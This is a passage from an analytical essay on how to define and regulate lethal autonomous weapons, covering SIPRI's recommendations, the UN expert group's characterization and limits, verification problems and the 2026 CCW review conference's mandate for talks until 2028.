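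Boulanin and Verbruggen of SIPRI had urged delegates to examine swarming and intelligence processing as well as targeting. Paragraph 25 covers the first two only where they help a weapon to identify, select or engage a target. But its phrase "operating together" may cover more of a network than SIPRI's definition of a weapon system, which includes separate sensors and communication links if the weapon needs them to engage a target.

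### Objections to a functional definition

One objection to the functional approach is that it describes degrees of autonomy, while a prohibition needs a line between permitted and banned weapons. Laws can set limits on a continuous scale, as they do for speed, but autonomy has no unit of measurement. The functional approach can avoid this problem if it is used only to establish whether a person or the machine determined the target. The answer is clear for the Harpy loitering munition, but not always for the Brimstone missile.

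Some delegates have replied that the talks need no definition. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* records an argument from an earlier session that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define nuclear weapons either. The comparison is weak because governments broadly agree on what a nuclear weapon is but not on what an autonomous weapon is. The case for postponing an exact definition is stronger. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) favoured general characteristics because they could accommodate new technology, and Ireland told the group in August 2026 that seeking a watertight characterization before negotiations was futile. A loose description is good enough to start negotiations, but it is less useful to an officer who has to know whether a rule covers a missile about to be launched.

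Another objection is that "select" and "attack" are vague. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), also by Sari, argues that selecting a target has many stages. In NATO practice, political leaders decide which kinds of target forces may consider, analysts find and examine candidates, and others confirm that each is a lawful target and set priorities. Just before the strike, the attackers must confirm that the object in front of them is the one they approved. Even with a highly autonomous weapon, people do some of this work.

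With Harpy, for example, people decide that active enemy radars are lawful targets, assemble the library of radar signals and set how close a match must be. The weapon then detects a signal, assesses the match and selects the particular radar to hit. Sari calls this last step individuation. A general decision that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the vehicle a sensor has found is a launcher rather than a civilian van.

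The meaning of "attack" is also disputed. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, so the user must be satisfied at that moment that every possible strike will be lawful. Sari replies that nobody can fully verify a target that the weapon has not yet found. The disagreement affects who must check the target and when, even if both sides agree that the weapon is autonomous.

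Sari urged the GGE to drop "identify" and treat it as part of "select". If a weapon must perform all three functions alone to meet the characterization, a government could claim that a token human contribution to one of them excludes the weapon. The group kept all three verbs, but 25A rules out the simplest version of this claim by stating that human choice of target characteristics is not enough to exclude a weapon. Sari's criticism supports a more detailed functional approach, since the way to clarify a vague function is to divide it into steps and ask who performs each one.

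A functional definition can also omit important characteristics. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who compared official definitions in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2022, argued that a definition should also address a system's ability to adapt and its purpose. Paragraph 25 treats a weapon with fixed rules and one that continues learning during a mission alike, although the second may be much harder to predict. The GGE dealt with adaptability outside the characterization. Under its December draft, for example, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This seems the better approach, because a definition that required adaptability would exclude Harpy, even though it chooses which radar to destroy.

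Purpose is harder to dismiss as a criterion, because a definition that ignores it puts a ship's last defence against missiles in the same category as a weapon that seeks out people to attack. The group considered proposals based on purpose and primary function but did not adopt them. Ireland had warned that wording about what a system was designed to do would create another loophole, since a government could describe almost any weapon as defensive. Capability is harder to relabel in this way, but outsiders cannot always establish it, as SIPRI's researchers found with many of the air defence systems in their catalogue.

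## What arms control can limit when autonomy is a matter of functions

A ban on a type of weapon works best when people can recognise the weapon. States that join the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, for example, declare how many anti-personnel mines they hold and then destroy them. Autonomy is a function, and it rarely marks out a distinct weapon that states could count and destroy in this way. The Super aEgis II sentry gun is the same machine whether or not an operator must approve each shot. A ban on the gun would therefore also rule out the mode its customers reportedly use, in which a person gives every order to fire.

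Under a functional approach, arms control can regulate what a weapon does. States could permit a weapon but limit which targets it may attack by itself, where and for how long it may search, and who must be able to stop it. For example, a navy might be allowed to send a radar-seeking loitering weapon over open sea for an hour, but not over a port for six. States could also prohibit a function for a particular kind of target, such as by forbidding any weapon, whatever its design, to select people as targets by itself.

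### Human control and Flight 655

The second of SIPRI's eight recommendations was to stop concentrating on "full" autonomy. Boulanin and Verbruggen argued that no weapon will ever be fully autonomous, because people program it and always limit its freedom of action at some level. They wanted delegates to ask how autonomy changes the nature, location and timing of human decisions, and how much control people should keep. With the Harpy, for instance, people make the decisive choices before launch, so a rule about the moment of attack would apply too late to affect them.

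Humans always keep some control over weapon systems, as the Defense Science Board also pointed out, but that does not establish how much control to require. The obvious minimum would be to require a person to approve every attack. Such approval is not always enough, since the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its captain authorized the launch.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a code of the kind airliners use. But crew members told their captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. They were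 fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an air attack. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so officers had to read it as a changing number on a smaller display.

A person decided to fire, so a rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing. Leaving the decision to Aegis might also have led to the same deaths, because correct measurements of height and speed do not show who is on board, and software told to fire at unidentified aircraft approaching the ship could have killed the same people. The captain lacked accurate information and the time to check it.

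*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a June 2020 report from SIPRI and the Red Cross that Boulanin wrote with three colleagues, addresses this problem by breaking human control down into practical measures. Some limit the weapon's targets and the time and area in which it operates. Others control its surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out of the area. A third kind lets operators supervise the weapon and step in. Approval of each shot is therefore one measure among several. A gun that defends a ship far from other traffic may need less supervision than the same gun in a busy strait.

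### Loitering weapons as a test case

SIPRI had already proposed, in its fifth recommendation, a way to find out which limits matter. Delegates would work through case studies of real weapons, starting with loitering weapons because these were offensive and already in use. They would vary the nature and complexity of the area, the loitering time, and the relationship between operator and weapon during the search to establish when using such a weapon is lawful and morally acceptable.

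These variables affect one another. Searching for six hours over empty sea may add little risk, but over a town it gives a radar crew time to park next to a hospital. An operator who watches the search can reduce some of this risk, but only while the radio link works, so jamming can change the human role mid-flight. SIPRI did not list the type of target among its variables, although a weapon that seeks radars raises different problems from one that seeks people.

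SIPRI's other suggested case was a swarm of small drones. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought swarms might need a new model of command, since one person can't follow every drone at once. Delegates would have had to compare several such models across different missions.

UNIDIR built something similar nine years later, a compendium of scenarios for the possible use of LAWS, which Lopez Conte (2026) describes in *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*. The scenarios cover air, land and sea, and include both wars between states and conflicts involving armed groups. Each comes with questions about compliance with IHL. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops that used the scenarios between 31 August and 3 September 2026, alongside the GGE's last session.

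UNIDIR's exercise covers more situations than SIPRI's proposal but addresses a narrower question, since SIPRI also wanted delegates to discuss what was morally acceptable. UNIDIR's workshops were optional early-morning events in the week when delegates were settling their final wording, so they probably improved attendees' understanding more than they influenced the text.

### Limits in the GGE's report

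The GGE had by then drafted similar limits. Bonnie Docherty described them to the group on 1 September in a statement published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Paragraph 36 of the draft called for human judgement and control and listed ways to achieve them. Commanders would restrict the scale of an operation, the type of target, the time, the space and the number of engagements. Only a human could change the system's targets and mission parameters, and people would have to be able to deactivate it. The list covers all three of SIPRI's variables and adds the type of target and the number of engagements. It gives no figures, so a commander would still have to judge where to set each limit, such as the maximum number of hours.

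The draft's prohibitions were more cautious. Paragraph 32 would forbid the use of LAWS if their effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. The ICRC called this prohibition essential, along with a requirement that LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. But IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the paragraph mainly applies an existing rule to LAWS.

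The ICRC wanted to go further by adding its proposed ban on LAWS that target people and a rule confining LAWS to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. That rule would exclude objects like a civilian bus, which can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one when they get off. A weapon launched hours earlier may not detect the change. The December 2025 rolling text had contained the "by nature" rule, but the July draft left it out.

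Delegates changed the draft again before they adopted it on 4 September. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Its statement appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The Chair told the same meeting that the final report includes prohibitions, a requirement of "control and human judgment", and a specification of how people exercise them. Putting "human" after "control" leaves room to argue that the control need not be human. Docherty had asked that the word apply to both terms.

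According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate read the report narrowly, saying that paragraphs containing "must" only reflect obligations a state already has. Türkiye also read the paragraph on mission parameters as still allowing a weapon to act autonomously within parameters a person has authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

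### Functions outside the limits

These limits apply to weapons that identify, select and engage targets. SIPRI's third recommendation was to keep other functions under scrutiny too. Navigation, swarming and self-repair can make an armed force more powerful even if people choose every target. Technology also spreads from one function to another. For example, software that helps a drone navigate by camera may later help it recognise a tank.

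The fourth recommendation concerns machine learning, which is relevant to all the functions. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought few delegates understood it and asked the GGE to clarify the difference between offline and online learning. A system that learns offline finishes its training before deployment, so engineers can test the version that will be used. One that learns online keeps changing in use, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Boulanin and Verbruggen also singled out the use of deep learning to train target recognition software, because it could affect whether a weapon passes a legal review.

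The hardest question of scope concerns AI decision support systems, software that analyses data and advises people on targets. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI compared these systems with autonomous weapons in June 2025. The two are clearly different in principle because a person decides whether to act on the software's advice, but an officer who receives hundreds of suggestions a day may approve them after a glance. The software has then done most of the target selection, yet the weapon that carries out the strike falls outside the GGE's characterization.

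There is a good case for examining LAWS and decision-support systems together, since a state could avoid rules on LAWS by adding a person who approves whatever the software proposes. The case for putting them under the same rules is weaker, because a limit on loitering time, for example, would not apply to a program that produces a list of targets. More useful rules for such a program would cover how long the reviewer has, what evidence the software shows and whether anyone records the reasons for approval. Decision support also includes much ordinary staff work, and a treaty covering all of it would be even harder to agree. SIPRI recommended scrutinizing the wider functions, which does not commit anyone to regulating them all at once.

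### What an inspector could check

Suppose states agreed that a person must approve every attack by a certain type of gun. An inspector could count the guns and examine their cameras, but the requirement for approval may exist only in software. The owner could demonstrate the permitted mode and switch to another after the inspector left.

Reading the source code would help an inspector only if they could confirm that the weapons in the field run the same version. With machine learning, even the right code would not show how the system responds to an unfamiliar scene, so the inspector would have to test the system. Governments are unlikely to allow much inspection of this kind. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the GGE's report requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

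The GGE's decision to define LAWS by capability makes one part of verification easier. An inspector would only have to establish whether any mode allows the weapon to attack unaided, not which mode soldiers use. Inspectors can sometimes tell this from the hardware. If a weapon searches for targets after launch and has no radio link, nobody can approve its attacks. The presence of a link proves much less, because the weapon may also be able to work without it. A software update could also quickly give a remotely controlled weapon the ability to attack unaided.

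Limits on place and time are somewhat easier to check from outside. Radar tracks, wreckage and video may show that a weapon flew beyond its permitted area, but they will rarely show whether a person chose the target. As a partial remedy, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed in 2013 that armed forces keep a record of each engagement, including the operator's part in it, and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the file with a treaty body. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it would expose later changes if an investigation required the state to produce the record. The scheme cannot detect a record that was false when it was made, and a state could cheat by not logging an attack.

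Checks inside a government can reach further. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful. UNODA's summary of a March 2026 SIPRI event also mentions procurement, when armed forces specify how people and machines will interact. A contract could require a human approval step, and testers could reject a gun without one. Such checks can restrain a government that wants to comply, but they give rivals little reassurance because each state reviews its own weapons and usually keeps the results secret.

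How much verification matters depends on what the rules are for. Armies follow many rules of international humanitarian law that no inspectors verify, such as the duty to take precautions to protect civilians, and investigators examine suspected violations afterwards. Limits on a weapon's targets and search area could work the same way. But if the aim is to stop an arms race, a government will want evidence that its rivals have given up the same capability, and that evidence is very hard to supply when the capability depends on software.

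### Civilian technology

SIPRI's remaining recommendations concern the civilian industries that lead much of the work on autonomy. The sixth is to learn from aerospace, car and robotics companies, which face similar questions about testing and human control. Aerospace engineers, for example, could explain how they verify advanced automated systems so that weapon reviewers could adapt their methods. SIPRI also cites the car industry's levels of automation as experience in measuring autonomy, although it argues against describing a whole system by a single level.

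The seventh recommendation was to avoid harming civilian innovation. SIPRI advised states to focus any monitoring on the final stage of development, when engineers adapt a technology to military requirements. Basic research in AI and robotics has too many uses to be practical to monitor.

The eighth recommendation was to find ways to stop terrorists and criminals from turning civilian technology into weapons. Most of the components are commercially available, and Boulanin and Verbruggen saw programmers' ingenuity as the main limit on such misuse. They suggested export controls and safeguards in hardware or software, including a way to deactivate a product. The last two recommendations are in tension. An armed group that fits a bought drone with explosives and recognition software has no military development programme to monitor, so controls would have to cover the civilian products that SIPRI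 wanted to protect.

### Whether existing law is enough

Governments disagree about whether any of these limits should become new law. Russia and the United States are among those who argue that existing law suffices, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It argued that IHL already applies in full, that states should choose their own methods of human control, and that LAWS could reduce wartime harm to protected people.

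Supporters of a treaty accept that IHL applies but doubt that it is specific enough. IHL places obligations on states and individuals, and some governments fear that nobody will be accountable when a machine selects the wrong target. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

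Austria's point is strong when applied to limits on functions. IHL obliges attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it does not specify how long a weapon may search before the attacker's information is out of date. Two armies could apply the law in good faith and set very different limits. A treaty along the lines of paragraph 36 would narrow the difference only a little, because it too would leave the figures to commanders. The ban on targeting people would change the law much more, which helps explain why it is harder to agree on.

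The number of countries in support depends on the question. Edwards reports that Stop Killer Robots lists 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. The 130 must include countries outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties. In its August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

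### The review conference of November 2026

At their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, the CCW's parties had to decide what would follow the GGE's report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

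Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, 16 November, and much of the work moved into informal meetings. Drawing on reports by NPR and Politico, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

The most detailed account of the bargaining is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article that clearly sides with the treaty's supporters. By Thursday evening, the draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone from the text.

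Under the mandate adopted on 21 November, government experts have until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and present their results. Stanciuc, citing Politico, writes that the decision omits the words "legally binding", so the resulting rules could be binding or optional.

About 100 countries had backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Two European Union diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye also resisted. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. In Løvold's headline, Russia and the United States share the blame, but in his account of the final hours, Russia refuses the last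 compromise.

The adopted wording omits both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and for limits on functions the second omission may matter as much as the first. With that phrase included, the experts would have had to write rules about what weapons may not do. Without it, they can still draft limits on targets, time and area, but they could instead produce only guidance on good practice. Any party can block either outcome.

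The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the deal proved that diplomacy can still deliver concrete results. Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW, where no single government could veto the text. States negotiated the Mine Ban Convention that way, but neither Russia nor the United States has joined it.
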